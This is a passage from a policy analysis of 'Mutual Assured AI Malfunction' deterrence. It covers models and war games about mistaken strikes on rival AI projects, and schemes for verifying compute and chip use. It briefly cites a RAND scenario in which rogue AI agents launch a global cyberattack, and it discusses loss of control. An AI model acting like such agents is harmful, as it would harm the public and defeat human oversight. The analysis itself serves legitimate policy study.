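*Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that models of this kind predict too much war because they assume that states can foresee shifts in power. In its own model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and war is less common when they account for the uncertainty in those estimates. This uncertainty is about how far power will shift, while Debs and Monteiro study uncertainty about whether the rival is investing at all. Both kinds would exist in an AI race. A government that doubts whether superintelligence would bring dominance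 has a reason to wait, even if it strongly suspects a secret project.

### When the target reacts

The Bayesian examples treat the chance of a secret project as a fixed number, but a rival's decision to build depends partly on how good it thinks the other side's intelligence is. Jelnov and his co-authors include that decision in their model, where one country may secretly build a bomb and its enemy can destroy the bomb with a limited strike. The enemy's intelligence is correct with a known probability. A country without a bomb can prove it by opening its facilities, but some governments would rather be attacked than inspected, perhaps because inspection would make them look weak at home.

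In their numerical example, intelligence is right 80% of the time. A country that refuses inspection builds a bomb 82% of the time, so the enemy thinks a bomb slightly more likely than not even when its intelligence agency reports "no bomb". If the country has built nothing and the agency correctly says so, the enemy still attacks 37.5% of the time.

The enemy sometimes attacks even after the agency reports finding nothing, because if it never did, a country could build and hope that the agency would miss it. As a result, a country that has built nothing may be attacked.

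The table applies the paper's formulas to other levels of accuracy, with the same payoffs.

| Accuracy of intelligence | Chance that a country refusing inspection builds | Chance of attack if it refuses inspection but has not built |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 84% |
| 80% | 82% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% | 9% |
| 95% | 6% | 4% |

The enemy is more aggressive when its intelligence is less accurate, but more accurate intelligence doesn't always deter a country from building a bomb. When accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the country builds more often, because the enemy attacks less often after a negative report and its intelligence agency still misses one bomb in five. Building becomes rare only when accuracy exceeds roughly 86%. The enemy then doubts even positive reports and ignores a few of them.

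Improving intelligence a little might therefore not stabilise MAIM, because it could tempt more states to start secret projects while reducing mistaken attacks. A large improvement would reduce both. In the model, both countries do at least as well when intelligence improves, so a target has a selfish reason to be observable. Jelnov and colleagues note that the suspected country might benefit from leaking information to its enemy.

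The percentages are based on the assumptions that a country can strike a weaker enemy without fear of serious retaliation and that the country under suspicion can't influence what the agency sees. Neither assumption fits the United States and China, so the percentages can't be used to estimate the risk of war between them. The reasoning about a target that refuses inspection probably still applies, because AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to refuse.

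Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, add that a government without a bomb might want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. This can lead to the same tragic outcome, in which the government refuses inspection and is attacked even though it has no bomb and the attacker's intelligence is accurate. It is hard to imagine a great power inviting a strike on its data centres, but a government might well invite a minor act of sabotage that it could publicise.

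### The spiral of mutual fear

The discussion so far has assumed that only one side considers attacking. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government fears that the other is about to strike. If China believes that the United States is near superintelligence, it may attack. If American leaders expect this, they may attack first, and China's leaders can foresee that.

The strike rule can include this fear. Let q be the chance that the rival attacks if the government waits, and let D be the damage the government would avoid by going first. Waiting now costs pL + qD, so the government strikes when:

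p > (K − qD)/(eL)

With D = 20 and the earlier values, the threshold is 20% if the government expects no attack, 10% if it thinks the chance of an attack is 25%, and zero if it thinks the chance is 50%. At zero, the government attacks whatever it believes about the rival's AI project. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear of attack lowers its own threshold, which gives the other side more reason to expect an attack.

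The spiral depends on D being large, meaning that striking first must protect the attacker. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this fear of surprise attack in 1960, when a first strike might have destroyed the other side's bombers on the ground. But a maiming attack, which destroys chips or corrupts a training run, leaves the victim with its missiles and hackers and a new reason to use them. D could therefore be close to zero, or even negative, and Arnold doesn't explain why going first would prevent the rival's attack. His spiral is more convincing if the AI system under attack is also the rival's main weapon, such as a model that runs its cyber operations.

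A strike on uncertain evidence is also more plausible if a state would lose its means of defence by waiting. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

A slower spiral can develop even if neither side gains by striking first. A government hides its projects because it fears sabotage. Its rival notices the secrecy, becomes more suspicious and prepares more seriously to attack, which gives the first government a better reason to hide. The Bayesian example represents this added suspicion by raising the initial estimate from 5% to 10%. The slower spiral seems the more likely danger under MAIM, at least while both sides keep secure nuclear forces.

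States may also sabotage each other without any misunderstanding. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the American and Chinese race for AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the model, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. Adding destabilising weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. This is unusual for repeated play, which often helps players to cooperate. Root finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. The outcome depends heavily on the payoffs he assigns.

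### When knowing more makes a race worse

Most of these models suggest that better information, or at least much better information, would reduce mistaken attacks. Other models cover accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, which can go faster by neglecting safety. Surprisingly, the danger in this model increases when the teams know more about each other.

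*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model and explains when this happens. Two states each have some research capability and choose how much to spend on safety. Spending more on safety reduces a state's performance in the race. The winner uses the technology, and the less it spent on safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a state minds its rival winning safely.

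Suppose both competitors know exactly how capable the other is, and the better performer is certain to win. The leader then chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the lead is 0.09, safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.9, the leader chooses complete safety and there is no risk. Learning each other's capability therefore makes a race safer if the gap is wide and more dangerous if it is narrow.

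Which effect is stronger depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. In their main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that, where luck matters more. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that leads by 0.1, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, wins about 65% of the time.

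Two Cold War cases illustrate the argument. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up competition because it showed Washington that a close rival had just overtaken it. The American satellite programme, until then a low priority, became urgent.

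South Africa's secret nuclear programme shows that concealment does not always lead to trouble. The country had assembled its first weapon by 1979 and built five more by 1990, without setting off a race or drawing an attack. Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases do not test the theory. South Africa also posed far less of a threat to the superpowers than a secret superintelligence project would.

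If a recursion turns a lead of weeks into one that nobody can close, an AI race is highly decisive, and showing two governments that they are nearly level could lead both to abandon safety work. If research remains a matter of luck and trial and error, the same information would do less harm. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, warns of the first kind of race. On its premises, a state that could see its rival's project clearly might be less likely to attack a harmless one, but more careless with its own project if the rival was close behind.

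In the volume on the AGI race, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about a similar trade-off. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable anyone else is, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race staying transparent, but when each side expects sabotage, governments have strong reasons to go faster and reveal less.

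The effect also depends on what a government learns. Evidence that a rival has not started a recursion lowers the estimate p in the strike rule and makes an attack less likely. A detailed ranking of the two countries' best models would show each side how little extra speed it needs to win. An observer with deep access to a laboratory would usually learn both whether a recursion has started and how the laboratory's models rank.

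## How likely a mistaken strike is, according to assessments and war games

Formal models can show when a government would attack on weak evidence, but not how often this would happen, because the modelers choose the inputs. Researchers, many of them at RAND, have tried to judge the odds by reasoning through scenarios and running war games.

### Is preventive war likely?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the race for AGI could tempt a state to go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. They assume that rapid progress continues and study the political consequences. They identify the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, apply them to AGI, and work through three scenarios in which the pressure to attack could lead to war.

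Researchers who have assessed the risk conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. If a preventive war did break out, they think a state would more likely be trying to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

The paper draws on the established theory of preventive war, including models by Debs and Monteiro and by Bas and Coe. In that theory, a state is more tempted to attack if it expects to lose a lot of power quickly and thinks an attack would prevent the loss. AGI might meet the first condition if it transforms the world as some people expect. It meets the second less well because developers can copy a model's weights and start again elsewhere. Burdette and Demelash also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects only modest productivity gains from AI, which would give states much less to fight over.

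Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter a great deal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, and writes that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI" (Clark, 2025). He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain how much powerful AI might change the world, or they can say little and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. Most people would choose to inform policymakers, but Clark doesn't think this fully solves the problem.

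MAIM's supporters face a worse version of the same problem. MAIM's threat of sabotage is credible only if leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would be a catastrophe for them, and leaders who believe this will also attack on weaker evidence. Delaney's advice to anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race is to make China more concerned about superintelligence. That would make the threat of Chinese sabotage more credible, but also make a Chinese false alarm more dangerous.

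"Low in absolute terms" could describe a 1% chance or a 10% one. The judgement also applies to military action. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive "attacks" where the first version referred to preventive war. An attack would not amount to a war if, for example, one state hit a data centre with a missile and the other chose not to respond. Neither version's conclusion has much bearing on covert cyber sabotage, which a state can try at far lower risk. The finding is therefore compatible with Root's model, in which the United States and China both choose sabotage.

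RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. Concealment makes the danger even harder to judge. This doubt should restrain a leader who is considering a missile strike, because the harms of a strike are nearly certain and the benefit is not. It is a much weaker restraint on a cyberattack that the victim may never trace.

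### Attacking to keep a monopoly

MAIM relies on the state that is behind to attack the one that is ahead. Burdette and Demelash think it more likely that a state that already has AGI would attack a rival that is about to get it.

One plausible reason is that the leader would have less to fear. In the earlier example, where losing the race does 100 units of harm, a state that would suffer 50 units in a war should never attack. If AGI gives the leader better defences and weapons, so that it would suffer only 25 units in a war and its attack has an 80% chance of working, the leader should attack once it is 31% sure of its target. These numbers are invented, but they show how an advantage in AI could make a state willing to act on worse evidence.

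Hidden projects would be a particular problem for a state defending a monopoly, because it would have to find every rival project, however small, and missing one could end its monopoly. By then, a dangerous project might need far fewer chips than it does today, and the state would be searching among buildings that look like hospitals and warehouses. Of the situations considered here, this one seems the most likely to lead to a physical attack on a harmless building. The state could reduce the risk by first hacking a suspected site's computers to learn what the chips are doing. It might also feel secure enough to tolerate a few small rivals.

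MAIM would offer little protection at this stage, because one state would already have crossed the red line despite its rivals' efforts to deter it. Those rivals would now face the threat of sabotage from that state.

### What players knew in Two Moonshots

War games let researchers watch how people in the role of leaders handle incomplete information. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president in a crisis, and someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion.

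The players first received American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI and wanted direct government support.

The scenario therefore gave the players much of what a real government would struggle to find out, including the Chinese programme's existence, purpose and cost. They still had to judge whether the 12-month deadline was realistic, and they saw a need to question the American company's claim too. Even with a cooperative company at home, they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

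Participants made many proposals that would have sped up American AI without affecting China's. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data.

The players disagreed about how to deal with China, depending on which danger they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering Chinese progress or accelerating American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. The size of the first-mover advantage they expected also affected how seriously players considered options that could destabilise relations with China. They all had the same intelligence, so better reports on the Chinese programme might not have led them to agree.

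Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Doing so could let a false alarm go unchallenged, because those procedures give officials from other agencies a chance to dispute a report.

Two Moonshots is weaker evidence of how a real crisis would end. China's programme was scripted, so there was no Chinese team to misread an American move or respond to it. The exercise also didn't test what players would do if the programme turned out not to exist.

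### Games that include attacks

RAND designed another game, Breakwater, to study attacks on a rival's AI industry. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game explores when competitors would use preventive measures, including cyberattacks and military force, to slow each other down. It also examines how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks that players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. These are the right questions for judging MAIM, but RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, and they can't yet provide a probability of a mistaken strike.

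Abecassis's essay for MIRI reports that covert sabotage in its tabletop games slowed both countries without stopping either, and calls this outcome a "stable dynamic". If real states behaved the same way, mistaken cyber sabotage could be fairly common without leading to war, because each side would treat sabotage as a normal part of doing research.

Players sometimes go further. A published account of another game describes non-nuclear missiles destroying data centres and removing much of the world's compute. Games can therefore show that people can imagine both outcomes, but the organisers' rules about how well each weapon works will affect which one players choose.

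Two more RAND exercises suggest that victims of an attack could also make mistakes. The *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited Americans' grievances about AI through an influence campaign and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack apart, and they struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond.

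In a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, a simulated committee of senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on that exercise also names attribution as a key need.

These results complicate Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage can deter without attribution, because a victim that guesses wrongly could retaliate against a state that did nothing. Delaney includes unattributed sabotage among China's options, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up data centres. If such attacks became common, American officials might blame Beijing for a fire that local protesters had started, and the United States could mistakenly strike China while defending its own project.

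### How much a few games can prove

Most war games have few runs and many uncontrolled variables. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that this would be unacceptable in other sciences, though it recognises that money and time are short. Players bring biases from their professional backgrounds, and their physical and mental state varies from day to day. Games also encourage players to act more than real leaders would, which probably makes attacks more frequent in games than in a real crisis.

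A few runs of a war game give a poor estimate of how likely a rare event is. Suppose players go through a game six times and nobody orders a physical attack. If the true chance of an attack were 39% per game, six games without one would still happen about one time in 20. To rule out a 1% chance with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 games without an attack. Even 300 games would be less informative if the players all came from the same few institutions in Washington.

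The games are better at revealing how people reason. For example, players in Two Moonshots who were given identical intelligence disagreed because they held different beliefs about AGI, and that finding is useful even without a precise count.

### What Delaney's 25% covers

Delaney gives the most explicit estimates in the debate: a 70% chance that China will fear an American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it then causes a six-month delay, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down, or about 25% for all three. Fear here means that China expects to be "near-totally disempowered", so that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power.

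His figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

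The last row is the most dangerous, but 17% is not an estimate of the chance of war. A long series of cyberattacks could cause the delay, and an American government that refused to back down might repair the damage and continue. The second row would also include some military attacks, such as a Chinese missile strike that set the United States back only four months.

Small changes in the estimates make a large difference to the result. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would increase the 25% to 39%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15%. Delaney treats the three claims as largely independent, but he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong American retaliation.

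He also does not estimate how many attacks would be mistaken. His first premise is about what China would expect, whether or not China is right. Mistaken strikes are therefore included both in the 42% chance that China causes a serious delay and among the attacks that fail to cause one. Estimating their probability would require knowing what share of the attacks would be aimed at harmless projects.

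Delaney's total combines cyberattacks and physical attacks, but he reasons about them separately. He considers cyberattacks already normal between states, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside present norms. He thinks a war over Taiwan would change that, because another attack on American soil would seem less extraordinary once the United States and China were fighting. During such a war, China would also have less time to check reports about an American laboratory.

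The focus on two countries leaves out Russia, which might have more reason to attack. Delaney points out that Russia, unlike China, can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A state with a weak AI industry would also lose little if its victim sabotaged that industry in return.

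### Does the danger come from MAIM or from the race?

MAIM's critics and defenders agree that bad intelligence could lead to an unjustified attack. They disagree about whether MAIM would make this more likely.

Mazarr argues that deterrence by sabotage would commit both sides to starting a war over ambiguous signs. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify this, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. In an earlier essay, Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller predicted that each side would scrutinise the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state might reach superintelligence before its rival attacked and then be able to block the attack. That possibility would give a fearful rival a reason to attack early.

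Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of the race itself. They claim that escalation is unavoidable among rational states that race without cooperative measures. With or without MAIM, intelligence agencies will spy on rival laboratories and cyber commands will prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job. On this view, MAIM adds agreed steps to threats that would exist anyway, so that a suspected state gets a warning and a chance to explain itself before anyone fires a missile.

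The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage such a bid is self-defence. Their argument is reasonable if the bid is real. But if the project is an ordinary commercial one, its owner will see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack, and will be no less likely to retaliate because the attacker sincerely believed it was acting in self-defence.

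Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger case on cyber sabotage. States already break into each other's networks in peacetime, so a declared policy of sabotaging AI projects would probably lead to few additional attempts, and it could help a victim interpret an intrusion.

Mazarr's objection is more persuasive for physical attacks. Governments don't currently treat a missile strike on a rival's data centre as a normal peacetime option, and a doctrine that places such a strike on an official escalation ladder could make it easier to consider. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to move in that direction anyway as leaders come to understand what superintelligence could do. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

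Mazarr offers some evidence that this shift has not happened yet. He writes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, and they expect a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model. If so, neither government is under much pressure to attack, and announcing MAIM now could create a fear that neither has yet. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single decisive threshold appeared.

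### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The disagreement is about how a race under MAIM's rules would compare with the same race without them. No government has adopted the rules, so current events are evidence only about a race without MAIM.

Still, how states behave without MAIM is informative. Abecassis asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from using export controls. If sabotage increased as AI improved, even without any government announcing a policy of sabotage, this would support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the race causes it. If governments held back even when they believed superintelligence was near, this would support RAND's critics.

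Physical attacks would be easy to count, but cyber sabotage would be harder because a corrupted training run can look like an engineering fault, and a company that discovers an intrusion may keep it quiet. The absence of known cyberattacks on frontier training would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened.

War games could test whether MAIM's rules make mistaken strikes less likely. Researchers would give some teams a published red line and an agreed ladder of responses, and give other teams neither. Both groups would receive the same ambiguous reports, and in some games the suspected project would be harmless. The researchers would record how often each group attacked a harmless project, counting cyberattacks and physical strikes separately. They could also vary how well the teams hid their projects, to see whether the rules still helped when players could observe very little.

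This would take far more games than RAND has reported for any single scenario. Suppose players without MAIM's rules physically attacked a harmless project in 30% of games, and the rules halved that to 15%. Researchers would need about 120 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They can't simply pool the six runs of Two Moonshots with the seven Societal Warfare games, because players in the two sets of games faced different crises.

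## Ways to make rival projects visible, or to need less knowledge of them

When states cannot see each other's AI projects clearly, they can agree to show each other more, or adopt policies that depend less on such knowledge. An agreement has to cover both the data centres a state declares and any it does not declare, and these require different methods.

### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues assume that states begin by declaring their large AI clusters and what they use them for. Suppose China gives the United States such a declaration. American inspectors would have to check four claims:

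1. The declared work took place as China described it.
2. That work followed the agreed rules. For example, a new model passed certain safety tests before its release.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. China has no other large clusters, and no scattered chips that could together do the work of one.

A state that wants to cheat will violate the claim that inspectors are worst at checking. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation of any of the first three claims 90% of the time, but would find an undeclared cluster only 30% of the time. They would then have about a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat, and better cameras in the declared data centres would not raise it. That is well short of the earlier deterrence example with a penalty of 50, where the chance of discovery had to be above 69%.

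"Large-scale" here means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller activities, partly because checking them could mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. A state could split a violation between a known site and a secret one so that neither part looked large, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each claim.

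### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors can start by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could do this immediately, by sending people to data centres and installing cameras to show that the chips stay there. Inspectors could also stay permanently. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But by counting chips, inspectors learn only where they are, not what they are computing.

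"Compute accounting" is meant to fill that gap. A chip owner logs what its chips do, inspectors check the log, and the owner then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden project. To check a training run, inspectors can repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on their own machines and compare the results. If 1% of the pieces were false, a sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one false piece.

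Power meters offer another check, because a cluster that used far more electricity than its declared work required was probably also doing undeclared work. But the readings will never match the declarations exactly. If a country has a million declared chips and inspectors can account for their work only to within 5%, the work of 50,000 chips could go unexplained. A state that can train one model across many sites could take a little capacity from each and stay within the margin of error.

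Network taps, which are devices attached to the cables between chips, could compare the data passing through with the work the owner declared. Features inside the chips could reveal even more. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed record of what the chip does.

The table sets out the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose.

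| Layer | What it could establish | Use against undeclared sites | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What a chip has run | Only if chip tracking covers every relevant chip | Versions exist, but need much stronger security |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Only with separate chip tracking | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
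| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computing a cluster did | Only with separate chip tracking | Needs tamper-proof equipment and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know and will report | Yes | Little preparation needed |
| Interviews with staff | Whatever staff reveal, including by inconsistent answers | Yes | Little preparation needed |
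| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | Yes | States already do this |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, but the hardware layers are far from that point. They expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until there is substantial progress on the technical problems. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, but Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024, when they judged that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research and development. But they thought a version of one type of secure device, which governments could add to existing chips, could be ready for use in under two years.

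Scher and Thiergart also favour the simpler measure of limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but not have to see any code.

This would do little to enforce MAIM's red line, because the limit deliberately allows running finished models, and that would make up most of a recursion. To detect a recursion, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on. Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research includes monitoring the content of AI systems' work and automated review of a company's code. Both are far more intrusive than counting chips or metering electricity, and they would still cover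 only the sites that inspectors knew about.

### Finding undeclared sites

An undeclared data centre still needs chips. If inspectors record each new chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says, a missing chip is a sign of a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart describe how a chip could help prove its location by replying to signals from servers around the world. The time each reply took would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. Each chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and an owner that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

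A missing chip shows that something is wrong but not where the chip went, which people are more likely to know. Scher groups his mechanisms by target and lists eight for covert projects, including whistleblowing, interviews, search warrants, sting operations and ordinary intelligence work. None of the eight depends on special equipment in the chips.

The model for paying whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties the commission collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families. The comparison has limits, because someone who reports a bank to the commission has the government on their side, while an engineer in a secret state laboratory would be informing on the government itself and would have to leave the country to collect the reward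 safely.

Inspectors with a tip also need the right to act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, and the state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Demanding such an inspection amounts to a public accusation, and a state that was wrong would embarrass itself and alert its rival to what it suspected. A state also has to know which site to inspect before it can use this right.

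Intelligence agencies would therefore still have to find most of the leads. Nuclear arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START gave this work some protection by allowing each side to use its own satellites and sensors to check compliance and forbidding the other to interfere. An AI agreement could protect satellites in the same way. Extending the protection to hacking would be much harder. Hacking would reveal more about a laboratory than satellites would, but it could also let the intruder copy the laboratory's models.

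Combining several weak methods can make detection likely. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, at least one would succeed 78% of the time, which is enough to deter in the earlier example. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the staff are few and loyal, so the real figure would probably be lower.

The agreement also needs a procedure for unclear evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. MAIM's escalation ladder goes straight from espionage to sabotage. Adding the intermediate steps would give an innocent state several chances to clear itself, but it would also give a guilty state more time to finish its project.

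### Why inspection can cost too much

States have rarely agreed to limit their weapons, even though building them is expensive for everyone. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame the difficulty of monitoring. They argue that inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security, and that often no level of inspection does both. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this argument to superintelligence.

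For example, suppose an agreement is worth 30 to the state under inspection, and its rival insists on an 80% chance of catching a violation. If each ten percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 3, the state loses 24 in total and accepts. If each exposes secrets worth 5, the state would lose 40, so it will agree to no more than 60% detection. The rival refuses, and they fail to reach a deal that both wanted.

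An inspector who could examine a model's weights and training code could also take most of what a rival would need to copy the model. Confidential computing is a technical response to this problem. Each side loads encrypted material onto a secure chip, a program that both have examined runs the test, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. In terms of the example, it would reduce what a state must give up for each ten points of detection. But Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers could break current versions, so for now a state would have to trust its most valuable files to equipment with known weaknesses.

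A declaration can also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that states could shield their data centres. But under MAIM, states are not supposed to harden their projects against attack, so a government would have to tell its rival where its data centres are and also leave them exposed.

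### When civilian and military work look the same

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied which ones, and they explain the result for AI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Inspection works best when outsiders can easily tell military uses from civilian ones, and when the technology is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are similar, and a closer look exposes more about other civilian and military activities when the technology is widespread.

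Nuclear power does fairly well on both counts. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. AI does badly on both, because a shop and an army can use the same model to plan deliveries and may run it on the same cloud service. Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, and they consider proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed.

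One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a kind of cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might require military systems to carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware and meet standards for explainable decisions that don't apply to civilian systems. States have separated military and civilian technology before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles looked much alike at their launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground and ran on liquid fuel.

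Military markings could make AI weapons easier to count, but they would not help much with MAIM's problem. The recursion that MAIM is meant to prevent could begin at a commercial company, on civilian hardware, with no military purpose, so even a perfect system of markings would class it as harmless.

Katzke and Futerman agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work. They are more hopeful about controlling only superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. States could also keep military AI out of the buildings that inspectors visit, so that inspections would expose fewer secrets.

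They warned in December 2024 that this could change if developers learned to spread training across sites or needed much less compute, and researchers have since made progress on both. The evidence from Anthropic also suggests that a recursion would probably grow out of a company's ordinary research instead of starting as a separate project. That fits Vaynman and Volpe's account better, at least while commercial laboratories lead the field.

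### How reliable verification has to be

Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification need not be very reliable. They think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that each state would rather hold back as long as the other did too. In their illustrative numbers, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let q be the chance that the other state is holding back. Restraint is the better choice when:

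10q > 2q + (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11%. Even poor inspections could provide that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on how much a state values racing while its rival holds back. If that is worth 9 instead of 2, the state needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival is holding back before it does the same. If it is worth more than 10, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and inspection helps only if it leads to punishment. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance is close to this last case. One that takes loss of control seriously sees less value in racing alone, so persuading leaders of that danger could reduce the amount of inspection an agreement needs.

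### Threats that need the transparency they demand

In his April 2025 essay for MIRI, David Abecassis argues that using threats to win inspections is circular, because a state needs inspections to make those threats. He thinks states could avoid this problem by threatening targets they can already see, such as ordinary AI companies or things unrelated to AI. This would be a form of blackmail, and he knows of no precedent for it. States would have reason to resist, and anyone who obtained inspections this way would have to check very carefully that they were genuine.

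MAIM's defenders can answer more simply that espionage, the first rung of their ladder, does not require the rival's consent. The evidence it provides may justify a mild threat even when it is too weak to justify a serious one. In the earlier Bayesian example, an alarm from a poor intelligence agency raised the chance of a dangerous project from 5% to 17%. That was below the 20% required for a major strike but well above the 5% required for covert sabotage.

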